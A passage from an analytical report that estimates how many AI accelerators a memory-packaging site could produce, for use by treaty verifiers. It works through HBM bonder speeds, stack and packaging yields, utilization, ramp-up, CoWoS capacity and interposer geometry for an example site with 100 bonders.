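Roughly half of these machines arrived during 2025, so the average number in place over the year was 325 to 585. The table leaves out the bonders that Samsung bought from Japanese suppliers and any that SK hynix ordered in the second half of 2024. It may also count some machines twice if SK hynix ordered them in 2024 and received them in 2025. The omissions probably outnumber the double counts, so a reasonable range for the average is 350 to 800, with 500 as a central value.

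Hanmi's factories could have produced more than this. TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor to Launch 2.5D TC Bonders* (2024) reported that the company planned to raise its capacity from 264 bonders a year to 420 in 2025. Hanmi's share of the estimated sales for 2025 is only 140 to 250. Sales of 420 machines would have brought in more than its reported revenue unless each machine sold for far less than any of the prices above.

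The total must exclude bonders used for other work. According to Patel, Intel owned nearly 300 TC bonders in January 2022 and used them for processors. Evertiq's *ASMPT secures orders for more than 50 chip-to-substrate bonding tools* (2026) describes another large group that packaging contractors ordered for AI processors. Adding Intel's machines alone would raise the central estimate from 500 to 800 bonders and make the average HBM bonder look almost 40% slower than it is.

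### Why real output is so much lower

Dividing 800 million dies by 500 bonders gives 1.6 million dies per bonder in 2025, or about 180 for every hour of the year. The average would be 260 an hour with 350 bonders and 115 with 800. Uncertainty in world output widens the plausible range to about 100 to 300 an hour.

Patel's range of 500 to 1,000 is roughly three to six times the central figure, and Kulicke and Soffa's lower speed for film is about seven times that figure. The simplest explanation is that rated speeds apply while a bonder is running, whereas the fleet average covers all 8,760 hours in a year, including those when a bonder was idle, under repair or not yet approved for production. The average also counts only dies in stacks that customers bought, although bonders spent time on stacks that later failed.

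New machines probably explain a large part of the gap, because the fleet may have almost doubled during 2025 and a bonder takes time to reach full output. Some may not have worked for the intended product, since Patel and colleagues report that a batch of ASMPT bonders that SK hynix ordered in late 2024 did not work for its 12-high HBM3E.

Bonders may also have been idle for lack of dies. HBM was in very short supply in the second half of 2025, but bonders weren't necessarily the bottleneck. Patel and colleagues identify the equipment for making the vertical connections through each die as the main limit on converting ordinary DRAM lines to HBM. TechInsights called 2025 a year of "short-term normalization" for the bonder market, which would be consistent with memory makers having bought more machines than they immediately needed.

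If bonders stood idle because other equipment was holding up production, the fleet average understates what they could have made. A state that had plenty of DRAM dies and wanted to get the most out of a few bonders could do better than 180 an hour. Verifiers can therefore use the average to estimate the likely output of an ordinary plant, but it would be unsafe as an upper limit for a secret one.

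### The result for 100 bonders

At the site with 100 bonders, each extra die per hour that every bonder can place adds 73,000 stacks a year if the stacks are 12 dies high. The table shows the output at different speeds, assuming eight stacks per accelerator and no losses in packaging.

| Dies per bonder per hour | Basis | Stacks per year | Accelerators per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,236 | Rated speed with film, running every hour | 90 million | 11.3 million |
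| 500 | Low end of Patel's range, running every hour | 36.5 million | 4.6 million |
| 300 | High estimate of the 2025 average | 22 million | 2.7 million |
| 180 | Central estimate of the 2025 average | 13 million | 1.6 million |
| 100 | Low estimate of the 2025 average | 7 million | 0.9 million |

The first row can't be right for a real plant, because at the rated speed 100 bonders would make more stacks than the world sold in 2025.

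The two lower speeds in the first two rows also enter the basic equation differently from the fleet averages. A running speed such as 500 replaces only bonds per hour, so the estimate still needs utilization and stack yield. A fleet average replaces all three factors because it already includes idle time and failed stacks, and multiplying it by utilization would count the idle hours twice.

A single value for bonds per hour has to fit both kinds of evidence. If bonders spent half of all hours in 2025 on stacks that customers bought, the fleet average of 180 would correspond to a running speed of 360, somewhat below Patel's range. A value of 500 lies between the two, and a range of 250 to 1,000 covers most of the disagreement. The rest of the example uses these figures. The value could be off by a factor of two in either direction, far more than any likely error in counting the machines.

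Knowing whether the bonders use film or reflow would narrow the range. If each process accounts for half of the world's dies, and tacking a die for reflow is twice as fast as bonding one with film, a fleet average of 180 dies an hour would mean about 135 for film and 270 for reflow. At those rates, 100 bonders would supply memory for 1.2 million accelerators a year with film and 2.5 million with reflow.

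Even with the slower process, the site would need only about six days at the average speed of the 2025 fleet to build the memory for the middle test quantity, 26,000 Nvidia-type accelerators. At the low estimate, it would need a little over ten days.

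## Yield losses between the memory die and the finished package

Some of the stacks a bonder builds don't work, and some of the good ones end up in accelerators that fail. The basic equation covers these losses with two factors, stack yield and packaging yield. Companies rarely publish either, so most figures come from unnamed sources in the press or from analysts' models.

### Points of loss

Memory makers test DRAM dies while they are still on the wafer and discard the ones that fail. HBM dies fail more often than ordinary ones, partly because they are larger and so more likely to contain a defect. TrendForce reported in 2024 that an HBM die was 35 to 45% larger than a die of the same capacity for DDR5, the standard server memory. If 90% of DDR5 dies worked, about 86% of dies 40% larger would work at the same defect density. Faults in the HBM dies' vertical connections lower the yield further.

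An and Zhao (2026), in *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era*, say a thinned HBM die is about one twenty-fifth as thick as conventional DRAM. Both work for Applied Materials, which sells equipment to control warping. A warped or misaligned die may fail to connect to the one below. According to a Korean report relayed by TrendForce, the maker throws away the whole stack if even one die is defective.

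Stacks that pass their test go to the packaging plant, where further losses occur.

| Stage | Typical failure | What the maker loses | Factor in the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer test | Faulty memory cells or vertical connections | One die | None |
| Thinning and cutting | Cracks, warping | One die | None |
| Bonding | Misalignment, open joints | The whole stack | Stack yield |
| Stack test | Faults that appear only at full speed or when hot | The whole stack | Stack yield |
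| Attachment to the interposer | Open joints, warping | Logic dies, stacks and interposer | Packaging yield |
| Mounting on the substrate | Warping, cracked joints | The same, plus the substrate | Packaging yield |
| Final test | Any fault missed earlier | The whole accelerator | Packaging yield |

The first two stages have no factor because a die that fails there never reaches a bonder. The maker loses part of a DRAM wafer but no bonding time. The same applies to logic dies. Epoch AI puts their yield at 50 to 85%, but the plant can discard the bad ones before attaching memory.

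### Why taller stacks fail more often

Suppose each bond succeeds independently with probability y. A stack of n dies needs n bonds, so it succeeds with probability yⁿ.

| Success rate per bond | 8-high stack | 12-high stack | 16-high stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% |
| 96% | 72% | 61% | 52% |

Patel and colleagues use the same rule, although they give 87% for a 12-layer stack at 99% yield per bond, slightly below the correct figure. Lowering the yield per bond from 99% to 98% reduces the output of a line making 12-layer stacks by about a tenth.

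The rule also gives the bond success rate from the stack yield. A 12-high line with a stack yield of 80% must have a bond success rate of about 98.2%. At the same rate, 16-high stacks would have a yield of 74%. Since each of these stacks also needs a third more bonds, the line would produce 30% fewer good stacks.

The calculation holds only if the maker tests the dies before stacking them. If 80% of the dies worked and the maker stacked them untested, only 7% of 12-high stacks would work, even with perfect bonding. Wafer tests miss some faults, and thinning can damage a die afterwards, so y has to account for hidden die defects as well as bonding failures.

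Repair raises the yield above what the rule predicts. DRAM dies have spare rows and columns of memory cells, and HBM has some spare connections, so a maker can often route around a small fault instead of discarding the stack.

Failures that cluster also ruin fewer stacks than the rule suggests. If 2% of bonds fail, 100 stacks of 12 dies will contain 24 failed bonds on average. If these are scattered at random, they ruin about 22 stacks. If they occur in threes within a stack, perhaps because one warped die spoils the bonds around it, they ruin only about 8.

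Height can have the opposite effect. Patel and colleagues point out that slight unevenness may be harmless over a few layers but unacceptable once it builds up over many. An and Zhao likewise expect warping and misalignment to worsen between 12 and 16 layers. The 74% above is therefore probably optimistic for a manufacturer's first 16-high product.

### Reported stack yields

The firmest figure comes from Kwon Jae-soon, the SK hynix executive in charge of yield, who told the Financial Times in May 2024 that HBM3E yield had almost reached the company's target of 80%. Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Reveals Trade Secrets* said this was the first time the company had disclosed the figure.

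Later figures are less reliable because most come from Korean newspapers citing unnamed people, as in TrendForce's *SK hynix Fast-Tracks HBM4 Development* (2025) and *Samsung's HBM4 Yield Reportedly Hits 80% as HBM Race Heats Up* (2026). Two further reports are in Korean and Chinese: 권 (2026), *메모리 반도체 3사, 'HBM4 수율' 경쟁 점화…하반기 수익 판가름*, and 杨 (2026), *消息称 SK 海力士 HBM4 良率已突破 70%*. Financial News' *Samsung pushes HBM lead as HBM4E yield tops 70%* (2026) attributes its figure for Samsung's HBM4E to a named source, the technology chief of Samsung's chip division, but the figure comes from an internal briefing.

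| Maker and product | Date | Yield | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix HBM3E | May 2024 | Almost 80% | Executive, on the record |
| SK hynix HBM4, 12-high, in testing | End of 2024 | 60% | One insider, via TrendForce |
| SK hynix HBM4, 12-high, in testing | February 2025 | 70% | One insider, via TrendForce |
| SK hynix HBM4 | August 2026 | "80% range" | Insiders' estimates, via TrendForce |
| SK hynix HBM4 | November 2026 | Above 70% | Korean press, via 杨 |
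| Samsung HBM4 | February 2026 | Below 60% | Korean press, via TrendForce |
| Samsung HBM4 | July 2026 | About 70% | Unnamed observers, via 권 |
| Samsung HBM4 | August 2026 | 80% | One industry source, via TrendForce |
| Samsung HBM4E, in reliability tests | June 2026 | Above 70% | Executive, at an internal briefing |
| Micron, all HBM | | No figure | |
| CXMT, all HBM | | No figure | |

The two production yield figures for SK hynix's HBM4 are hard to reconcile. Yields seem unlikely to have fallen between August and November, because the company told investors in late October that they had exceeded its plan and that it had raised its internal target. The November report may have given a more cautious estimate, or its source may have measured something else.

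Reports seldom explain what their yield figures cover. In 2024, Wccftech's *HBM Manufacturers Witnesses Low Yield Rates* put the overall yield of HBM at about 65%, while I-Connect007's *HBM Prices to Increase by 5–10% in 2025* quoted a TrendForce analyst's range of 40 to 60% for the vertical connections in HBM3E. SK hynix's 80% figure is also from 2024. The company may have had much higher yields than its rivals, but the three figures probably also measure different things.

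For an estimate based on a bonder count, a yield that includes dies lost at wafer test is too low to use in the equation. Patel and colleagues believe that wafer processing causes more of HBM's yield problems than stacking does. If a reported 80% covered both stages and 90% of the dies had passed the wafer test, the stack yield would be 89%. Samsung's 80% probably refers to stacks alone, because the yield of the underlying DRAM was only a little above 80% early in 2026. Unless that yield has improved a lot since then, a combined figure of 80% would require almost perfect stacking.

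There is little evidence about Micron's yields. Asia Business Daily's *Lack of Essential TSV Process Experience for 5th Gen HBM Production* reported in 2024 that the industry expected Micron's output to fall short because the company had little experience with vertical connections. A year later, however, Patel and colleagues reported that Samsung had the worst yields.

For a verifier interested in China, the most important gap in the yield data is CXMT. AleksandarK's *CXMT Achieves 80% Yield for DDR5 Chips* relays a Citigroup estimate for the company's ordinary memory, but that estimate doesn't cover stacking. Mujtaba's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reports that CXMT's HBM3 was still in testing in 2026 and that an industry source thought mass production that year unlikely. If the source is right, Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 Ascends with Chinese-made HBM in 2026 may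 be too high, since it assumes the chips use HBM3 or newer.

### Packaging yields

Packaging has a higher yield than stacking. Epoch AI assumes a yield of 95 to 99% for CoWoS-S, the mature version with a silicon interposer. CoWoS-L, which uses small silicon bridges and was adopted by Nvidia for Blackwell, had lower yields at first. A change to a manufacturing mask fixed the main problem by late 2024, but Epoch AI still assumes a lower yield than for CoWoS-S. Both yields are modeling assumptions rather than TSMC measurements.

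Losses also compound as parts are attached to the package. A Blackwell-type accelerator has two logic dies and eight memory stacks, so the plant has to attach ten parts. If each attachment works 99.5% of the time, about 95% of packages survive this step. With twenty parts, about 90% would. Epoch AI makes the same point about Huawei's plans for larger packages, which are more likely to fail and more expensive to lose.

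A failed package usually wastes the good memory and logic inside it. To finish 1,000 Blackwell-type accelerators at 95% yield, a plant has to start 1,053 and loses about 420 working stacks. At 80% yield, it has to start 1,250 and loses 2,000 stacks, which took 24,000 die placements to build. Some of this memory may be recoverable. Patel and colleagues report that buyers in China desolder HBM from finished GPU packages to get around export controls, so a state short of memory might try to salvage stacks from failed packages.

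Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield of 80% for Huawei's Ascend, and its estimate of the company's memory stockpile depends heavily on that number. Epoch AI starts from 13 million foreign stacks and assumes that Huawei received 80% of them, or 10.4 million. By the end of 2025, Huawei had made about 300,000 accelerators with four stacks each and 610,000 with eight, which contain 6.1 million stacks in total. At a packaging yield of 80%, making them would have used 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more eight-stack accelerators at the same yield.

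With a packaging yield of 70%, the same calculation leaves enough memory for 150,000 accelerators, and with 95% it leaves enough for 475,000. The effect is large because yield affects both the estimate of how much memory has already been used and the number of accelerators the rest can produce. An analyst estimating a state's remaining memory should therefore treat packaging yield as a major source of error, even though it has a modest effect on annual output.

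### Yield learning

Yields rise as a manufacturer gains experience. Engineers trace failed stacks to a particular machine, material or setting, correct it, and check whether the next batches improve. Samsung's HBM4 yield reportedly rose from below 60% to 80% in six months, ahead of a year-end target. If that is accurate, the same bonders would have produced at least a third more good stacks in August than in February, and an inspector counting machines could not have detected the increase.

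How much a manufacturer learns depends on how much it produces. Park Moon-pil, an SK hynix vice president, attributed the company's lead in HBM to its experience of mass production, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix "The Secret to Being No.1 in HBM is Know-how"*. Huawei seems to be taking the same approach with a different technology, stacked logic dies. It plans to use them in several generations of phone chips, which sell in the tens of millions, before it uses them in an Ascend accelerator.

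Yield drops when a manufacturer moves to a new product. TrendForce's *Manufacturing of HBM3e 12hi Products Requires Overcoming Learning Curve for Yield Rate* (2024) warned of a long learning curve for 12-high HBM3E, although SK hynix had already raised its HBM3E yield to close to 80%. A verifier should therefore be wary of applying an established product's yield to its successor, even at the same plant.

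Outsiders can be wrong about established products as well. Before SK hynix disclosed its yield in 2024, the industry had guessed 60 to 70%, according to TrendForce. An analyst who used the middle of that range would have underestimated the number of good stacks by almost a fifth, even though SK hynix is a listed company whose customers, suppliers and competitors all talk to journalists.

A secret line would have none of these sources, and its yield could be higher or lower than a commercial plant's. Building 26,000 Nvidia-type accelerators takes only about 210,000 good stacks, which gives engineers little material to learn from. But a state could copy the settings of a declared plant and transfer its most experienced staff. A yield of 40% would be plausible for an inexperienced team, and 80% for one that had made the same product elsewhere.

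### Yield as a choice

Yield depends on the standard that products are tested against, which the manufacturer or its customer sets. A stack that is too slow or runs too hot for Nvidia might be acceptable to a government that cannot buy anything better. Manufacturers can also trade yield against volume, for example by bonding more slowly and carefully.

An accelerator with only three of its four memory stacks working could still run many models, so a state building a hidden stock would have good reason to keep it. Epoch AI concluded that Huawei is unlikely to be selling such units as the 96 GB version of its Ascend 950DT, which normally has 144 GB in four stacks. Losing one stack would leave 108 GB and cut the memory bandwidth by a quarter, but Huawei lists the same bandwidth for both versions. Shorter stacks are a better explanation for the 96 GB version.

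A plant can also cheat by understating its yield. If it starts 1 million packages and declares a yield of 80% when the real figure is 95%, it can divert 150,000 working accelerators and record them as scrap. Inspectors who knew exactly how many packages were started would still miss this unless they also checked the scrap.

### The effect on the 100-bonder estimate

For the site with 100 bonders, 80% is a reasonable stack yield for an established product, with a range of 60 to 90%. Since the accelerators resemble Blackwell, a packaging yield of 95% is plausible, with a range of 80 to 98%. The table applies these yields to 500 dies per hour, without allowing for idle time.

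| Case | Stack yield | Packaging yield | Both combined | Accelerators per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 80% | 48% | 2.2 million |
| Central | 80% | 95% | 76% | 3.5 million |
| High | 90% | 98% | 88% | 4.0 million |
| No losses | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4.6 million |

The low and high cases differ by a factor of 1.8, compared with a factor of four for the range of bonder speeds.

Yield cannot exceed 100%, which helps a verifier estimate the most a site could have made. Perfect yields would raise the estimate based on central values by only 32%. Uncertainty about a secret line's yield therefore mostly affects the low end of its estimated output.

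The estimate based on the 2025 fleet average is 1.6 million accelerators a year, and only the packaging yield has to be applied to it. A 95% yield lowers the estimate by about 80,000. Each percentage point of packaging yield changes it by about 16,000 accelerators, so an error of two points would be larger than the middle test quantity of 26,000.

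## Working hours, utilization and ramp-up

No bonder runs for all 8,760 hours of the year. Machines break down, wait for dies and stand idle when nobody is on shift, and a new one may take months to make anything a customer will accept. Utilization, the u in the basic equation, accounts for all of this lost time.

### How the industry classifies machine time

Chip makers and their suppliers record machine time using a standard called E10, which the trade association SEMI first published in 1986. It assigns every hour to exactly one of six states. The table gives the definitions from FabTime (2009), a newsletter for managers of chip factories. It also uses assumed shares to show how a bonder in a plant that runs day and night might divide a year among the states.

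| State | What it covers | Share of year | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive | Making products, including rework | 65% | 5,694 |
| Standby | Ready to run, but short of material, operators or supporting equipment | 15% | 1,314 |
| Engineering | Experiments on the process, machine or software | 5% | 438 |
| Scheduled downtime | Preventive maintenance, changing consumables, setup | 8% | 701 |
| Unscheduled downtime | Repairs, waiting for repairs, checks afterwards | 7% | 613 |
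| Nonscheduled | Unstaffed shifts, factory shutdowns | 0% | 0 |

Switching a line from one product to another counts as setup, so it falls under scheduled downtime. A line that switched between 8-high and 12-high stacks every week, taking four hours each time, would lose 208 hours a year, or 2.4% of the year.

The industry uses "utilization" in more than one sense. FabTime divides productive time by productive plus standby time, which gives 81% for the bonder in the table. Dividing the same productive time by all calendar hours gives 65%. A verifier who multiplied the 8,760 hours in a year by the plant's 81% would overestimate output by about a quarter.

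Factories also use a broader measure, overall equipment effectiveness, which SEMI defines in a separate standard. It is the share of time a machine is productive, multiplied by its speed relative to the theoretical maximum and by the share of its products that are good. A bonder that is productive 65% of the time, at 90% of its theoretical speed, with a stack yield of 80%, has an effectiveness of 47%. Since this figure already includes yield, multiplying by stack yield again would make the output estimate a fifth too low.

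Plants have some freedom in how they classify lost time. INFICON's *What Do We Mean When We Refer to Tool Availability?* recommends recording time as downtime if production could not have used the machine, even when engineers were working on it. A plant might instead record the same hours as engineering time. The choice doesn't affect productive hours, but it affects how much spare time the plant appears to have. A state that wanted to hide spare capacity could record idle hours as maintenance.

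### Shifts

The number of shifts can affect output more than all the other losses combined. The next table assumes eight-hour shifts, 52 weeks a year with no holidays, and tools that are productive for the same 65% of staffed hours. The last column uses the central values for the 100-bonder site: 500 dies an hour, a stack yield of 80% and a packaging yield of 95%.

| Working pattern | Staffed hours | Productive hours | Utilization | Accelerators per year |
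|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shift, five days | 2,080 | 1,352 | 15% | 0.5 million |
| Two shifts, five days | 4,160 | 2,704 | 31% | 1.1 million |
| Three shifts, five days | 6,240 | 4,056 | 46% | 1.6 million |
| Continuous | 8,760 | 5,694 | 65% | 2.3 million |

Continuous running gives more than four times the output of a single shift. The real difference would be a little smaller, because a plant that closes at night can do its maintenance then.

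Large packaging plants probably run continuously or close to it. ASE, a Taiwanese company that packages chips for other firms, told investors that higher labour rates over the Lunar New Year had reduced its profit margin in early 2026. This suggests that its lines kept running through the main holiday of the year. A secret plant might have fewer trained staff and run fewer shifts.

### Reported utilization

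ASE's packaging and test lines ran at around 80% of capacity in the last quarter of 2025, according to TechInsights' *Company Earnings* (2026). Utilization was about the same in the following quarter. Kenneth Hsiang, the company's head of investor relations, called the figure "slightly misleading" on the call transcribed in MarketBeat's *ASE Technology Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2026). ASE was installing new lines that did not yet earn revenue and consolidating old ones. Both lowered the average, so the lines in normal use were somewhat busier than it suggests.

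Early in 2026, the bonder manufacturer Kulicke and Soffa put its customers' utilization above 90% in China and at about 80% in the rest of Asia, North America and Europe, according to MarketBeat's *Kulicke and Soffa Industries Q1 Earnings Call Highlights*. The company put utilization for memory above 85%, according to AllMind's *KLIC Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, but that figure was for ball bonders, which attach fine wires to chips, so it is only indirect evidence about the machines that stack HBM.

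These percentages probably compare output with what each company considers full capacity, which already allows for maintenance. If full capacity is 80% of calendar hours, as in the illustrative year, 80 to 90% of capacity is 64 to 72% of calendar hours.

### Why the CoWoS share is only a proxy

Epoch AI estimates that the four leading US designers' share of TSMC's CoWoS supply was 98% in the last quarter of 2024. The share fell from 99% to 83% in the first half of 2025, then was 86% and 84% in the last two quarters. These figures measure how much of the supply went to those designers, not how heavily TSMC used its packaging tools.

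Other customers' packages use the same tools, so every tool could be busy even with a share of 84%. The capacity figures also allow for normal downtime, so even at 99% of capacity the machines would be stopped for part of the year.

Epoch AI estimates both the designers' use of TSMC's capacity and the capacity itself without machine records. It infers use from chip sales and inventories, and capacity by drawing a straight line between year-end estimates. The two numbers were so close in the first quarter of 2025 that the designers used more capacity than existed in a meaningful share of its simulations.

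An average across all lines can also hide large differences between them. In mid-2025, unsold stocks from the older CoWoS-S process were reportedly building up while CoWoS-L, which Nvidia needed for Blackwell, remained scarce. Some tools may therefore have been idle while others could not keep up with demand.

The fall from 99% to 83% probably reflects some spare capacity, since TSMC was adding tools quickly and Epoch AI finds that memory had replaced packaging as the main bottleneck. A packaging line without memory stacks goes into standby. This could also happen with newer products. *Further upside for CoWoS capacity expansion* (2026), from the brokerage KGI, warned that a redesign of SK hynix's HBM4 base die could delay shipments by about three months.

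By mid-2026, packaging was scarce again. Wang (2026) reported in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, described CoWoS capacity in July as "extremely tight". Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that the shortage continued in the third quarter. A utilization figure from one year may therefore be wrong for the next, even at the same plant.

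### From order to full output

A new tool passes through several stages before it produces at its full rate. The supplier has to build and deliver it, and the plant has to install it, tune it and train people to run it. Customers then test sample products before they accept the line's output, and yield keeps rising after that.

Delivery alone takes most of a year when demand is high. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) gives lead times of at least seven to nine months for packaging equipment, and *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* (Tom's Hardware, October 2026) gives eight months.

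ASE's experience suggests how long the stages after delivery take. Its most advanced lines use many different machines that must be installed as a full set, whereas wire bonders can be added a few at a time. Hsiang said that these lines take longer to tune as a result. They were still being tuned and qualified in late April 2026, and ASE expected most of their revenue in the fourth quarter, at least five months after installation. Including delivery time, it takes a year or more to get from order to substantial output.

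A whole plant takes longer to fill. TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) said that AP8, a former display factory TSMC bought in Tainan, would start small-scale production by the end of 2025. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026) forecasts that AP8 will exceed 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month by late 2026. If both forecasts are right, AP8 will take about a year to go from its first products to large-scale output. KGI lists land, cleanrooms, construction and trained staff as the limits on TSMC's expansion, and even a well-funded state could run short of trained staff.

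Yield learning overlaps with the other stages. CoWoS-L yields kept improving through 2025. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reports that CoWoS yields were above 98% by May 2026. There is less evidence about HBM lines, but Samsung's reported improvement with HBM4 took six months.

Ramp-up can cause a large error in an estimate based on a tool count. Suppose that 50 of the site's 100 bonders ran at the full rate all year, and that the other 50 arrived on 1 July and rose steadily from zero to the full rate over six months. The new machines would produce the same output as 12.5 bonders running all year, so the site's output would equal that of 62.5 bonders. An inspector who counted 100 in December and assumed a full year's work from each would overestimate the year's output by 60%.

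### The snapshot error

The same problem affects capacity figures. TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, and analysts usually estimate it for the end of the year. Their estimates are 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month for the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 for the end of 2025. If capacity rose in a straight line between the midpoints, from 37,500 to 70,000, it averaged 53,750 wafers a month, or 645,000 for 2025. Multiplying the later midpoint by 12 gives 840,000, which is too high because TSMC had that much capacity only at the end of the year.

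| Year | Capacity at year-end (wafers per month) | Year-end midpoint × 12 | Total with a straight-line ramp | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – | – | – |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 450,000 | 312,000 | 44% |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 840,000 | 645,000 | 30% |
| 2026 | About 130,000 | 1,560,000 | 1,200,000 | 30% |

The figures for 2023 to 2025 are the ones Epoch AI uses. The 2026 figure comes from 许's *报道：台积电拟上调先进封装价格10%-20%，英伟达、AMD成本承压*, which relays a Taiwanese newspaper's forecast that capacity would pass 130,000.

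If C₀ is the capacity at the start of the year and C₁ the capacity at the end, a straight-line ramp makes the year-end figure too high by a factor of:

2 × C₁ / (C₀ + C₁)

An estimate of annual output based on year-end capacity is accurate if capacity did not grow during the year, and a third too high if it doubled. TrendForce reports that TSMC expects CoWoS capacity to grow by more than 80% a year between 2022 and 2027, which would make a typical year-end estimate about 29% too high. An estimate based on January capacity would be too low. For 2025, it would have given 450,000 wafers, 30% too few.

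Linear growth in capacity between two snapshots is only a guess. If TSMC had added all of its new capacity in the second half of 2025, the year's total would have been about 550,000 wafers, and if in the first half, about 740,000. Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia used 377,000 wafers, or 58.5% of the supply, implies a total of 644,000 for 2025, but this is not an independent check because it relies on the same capacity figures. For 2024, Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia imply about 350,000 wafers, 12% more than linear growth would give. An inspector could avoid most of this uncertainty by counting tools every quarter.

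Forecasts of capacity are less reliable than estimates of current capacity. In December 2024 the expected figure for the end of 2026 was 90,000 wafers a month. By June 2026 it was 120,000 to 140,000, according to TrendForce. By March 2026 KGI had raised its forecast for the end of 2027 from 155,000 to 170,000, and by July Chen was reporting at least 200,000.

### Lags between packaging and shipment

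Epoch AI assumes that packaging starts eight weeks before shipment, the middle of a range of 6 to 10 weeks. It therefore assigns two-thirds of the packaging for each quarter's sales to the previous quarter. Memory is ready 8 to 16 weeks before shipment, and logic dies are ready 8 to 14 weeks before.

When output is steady, the lag between starting an accelerator and shipping it makes little difference to a yearly total, because the accelerators carried over from the previous year offset those left unfinished in December. When output grows by 80% a year, an eight-week lag means that a plant starts about 9% more accelerators during the year than it ships.

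The lag also makes it harder to compare production with deliveries. At 65% utilization, the 100-bonder site would make about 43,000 accelerators a week. A verifier who assumed a lag of eight weeks when it was really six or ten would place about 87,000 accelerators in the wrong year, more than three times the middle test quantity of 26,000. The mistake would cancel out over several years, but a verifier looking for a breach might not be able to wait that long.

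Finished accelerators can also stay in storage for months. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025. The H200 has the same computing speed as the H100, so this ordinary commercial stock was seven times the middle test quantity of 100,000 H100-equivalents. A verifier comparing production with sales would have to inspect warehouses before treating a gap between the two as evidence of cheating.

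### Running declared tools harder

A state could also make extra accelerators on machines it has already declared. In the illustrative year, the bonder spends 15% of its time on standby and 5% on engineering. Using all of that time for production would raise utilization from 65% to 85% and output by 31%. Postponing scheduled maintenance could temporarily raise utilization by up to 8 more percentage points, at the risk of more breakdowns later.

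Output can surge much more at a plant that normally works fewer hours. Moving from two shifts on weekdays to continuous running would roughly double output, if the plant could find enough staff and components. A busy plant has little spare capacity. Hsiang told ASE's investors that the company's capacity was finite, with "limited ability to be pulled forward".

Even a small surge in utilization could matter, because each percentage point at the 100-bonder site adds about 35,000 accelerators a year at the central speed and yields. To make 26,000 extra, each bonder would need only 66 more productive hours a year, or about an hour and a quarter a week. The largest test quantity, 260,000 Nvidia-type accelerators, would take less than 13 extra hours a week per bonder.

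### Utilization for the 100 bonders

For an established site that runs continuously, 65% is a reasonable central value. It matches the illustrative year and the lower end of the range implied by the reported figures for packaging lines. The high value is 85%, which a plant might sustain if it did almost no engineering work and rarely had to wait for dies. The low value is 40%, close to what the result would be if half the bonders had arrived midway through the year. A plant working two shifts on weekdays would fall below this range, but few owners would leave machines worth $200 million to $300 million idle every night and weekend.

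| Case | Utilization | Productive hours per bonder | Accelerators per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 3,504 | 1.4 million |
| Central | 65% | 5,694 | 2.3 million |
| High | 85% | 7,446 | 2.9 million |
| Every hour of the year | 100% | 8,760 | 3.5 million |

The high case is about twice the low one, a wider spread than for yield but narrower than for bonder speed.

The 2025 fleet average was 180 sold dies per calendar hour. At 65% utilization and a stack yield of 80%, this implies that bonders placed about 350 dies per productive hour. The figure rises to about 400 if the machines bought during 2025 arrived evenly over the year and each took six months to reach full output. Both figures are within the range of 250 to 1,000 but below the central value of 500, so 2.3 million accelerators a year may be somewhat high for an ordinary plant.

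## How many accelerators an interposer wafer provides

The estimate from bonders has a wide range mainly because outsiders don't know how fast the machines work. Interposers give a second estimate that avoids this problem:

A = W × p × y₂

W is the number of interposer wafers a year, p is the number of packages per wafer, and y₂ is the packaging yield. Neither TSMC nor the chip designers disclose p. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists it among the values the group estimates from chip specifications and analysts' reports. But p depends mostly on geometry, so an analyst who knows which chips sit on the interposer can usually calculate it to within one or two packages.

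### Fitting rectangles on a disc

Epoch AI estimates the size of the interposer from the layout of the logic dies and memory stacks on top of it, allowing 11 × 11 mm for each stack. It then calculates how many of these rectangular interposers fit on a 300 mm wafer, excluding the rim.

Nvidia's H100 has an 814 mm² logic die and six memory positions (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023, *AI Capacity Constraints*). In the most common version, one of the six positions holds a blank piece of silicon for support. Together the seven pieces cover about 1,540 mm². In 2020, TSMC and Broadcom announced a 1,700 mm² interposer that also holds up to six memory stacks (Shilov, 2020, *TSMC & Broadcom Develop 1,700 mm2 CoWoS Interposer*). It is a reasonable stand-in for the H100's interposer.

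The B200's two logic dies (about 800 mm² each) and eight memory stacks together cover about 2,570 mm². 3DTested's *TSMC mulls massive 1,000W-class multi-chiplet processors with 40X the performance* puts the largest CoWoS interposer at 2,831 mm² and lists the B200 among the products that use this size. The chips therefore cover 91% of the interposer in both products, so the two interposer sizes are at least consistent. The B300 has the same number of dies and stacks, so its interposer should be the same size as the B200's.

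A package is complete only if all four of its corners lie on the usable part of the wafer. Epoch AI allows for a 3 mm rim on logic wafers. With the same rim here, every corner must be within 147 mm of the centre:

x² + y² ≤ 147²

A wafer holds 16 B200 interposers of 54 × 52.5 mm, in five rows of 2, 4, 4, 4 and 2. The outer corners of the top and bottom rows are 142 mm from the centre, so they just fit. A wafer holds 28 H100 interposers of 50 × 34 mm, in six rows of 4 and two rows of 2.

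Dividing the wafer's area by the interposer's area gives 25 interposers for the B200 and almost 42 for the H100. These figures are 56% and 49% too high because they include the partial rectangles around the edge. For small chips, engineers often correct the area ratio by subtracting πd/√(2a), where d is the diameter of the usable disc and a is the area of the chip. For interposers, this formula subtracts too much and gives only 12 for the B200.

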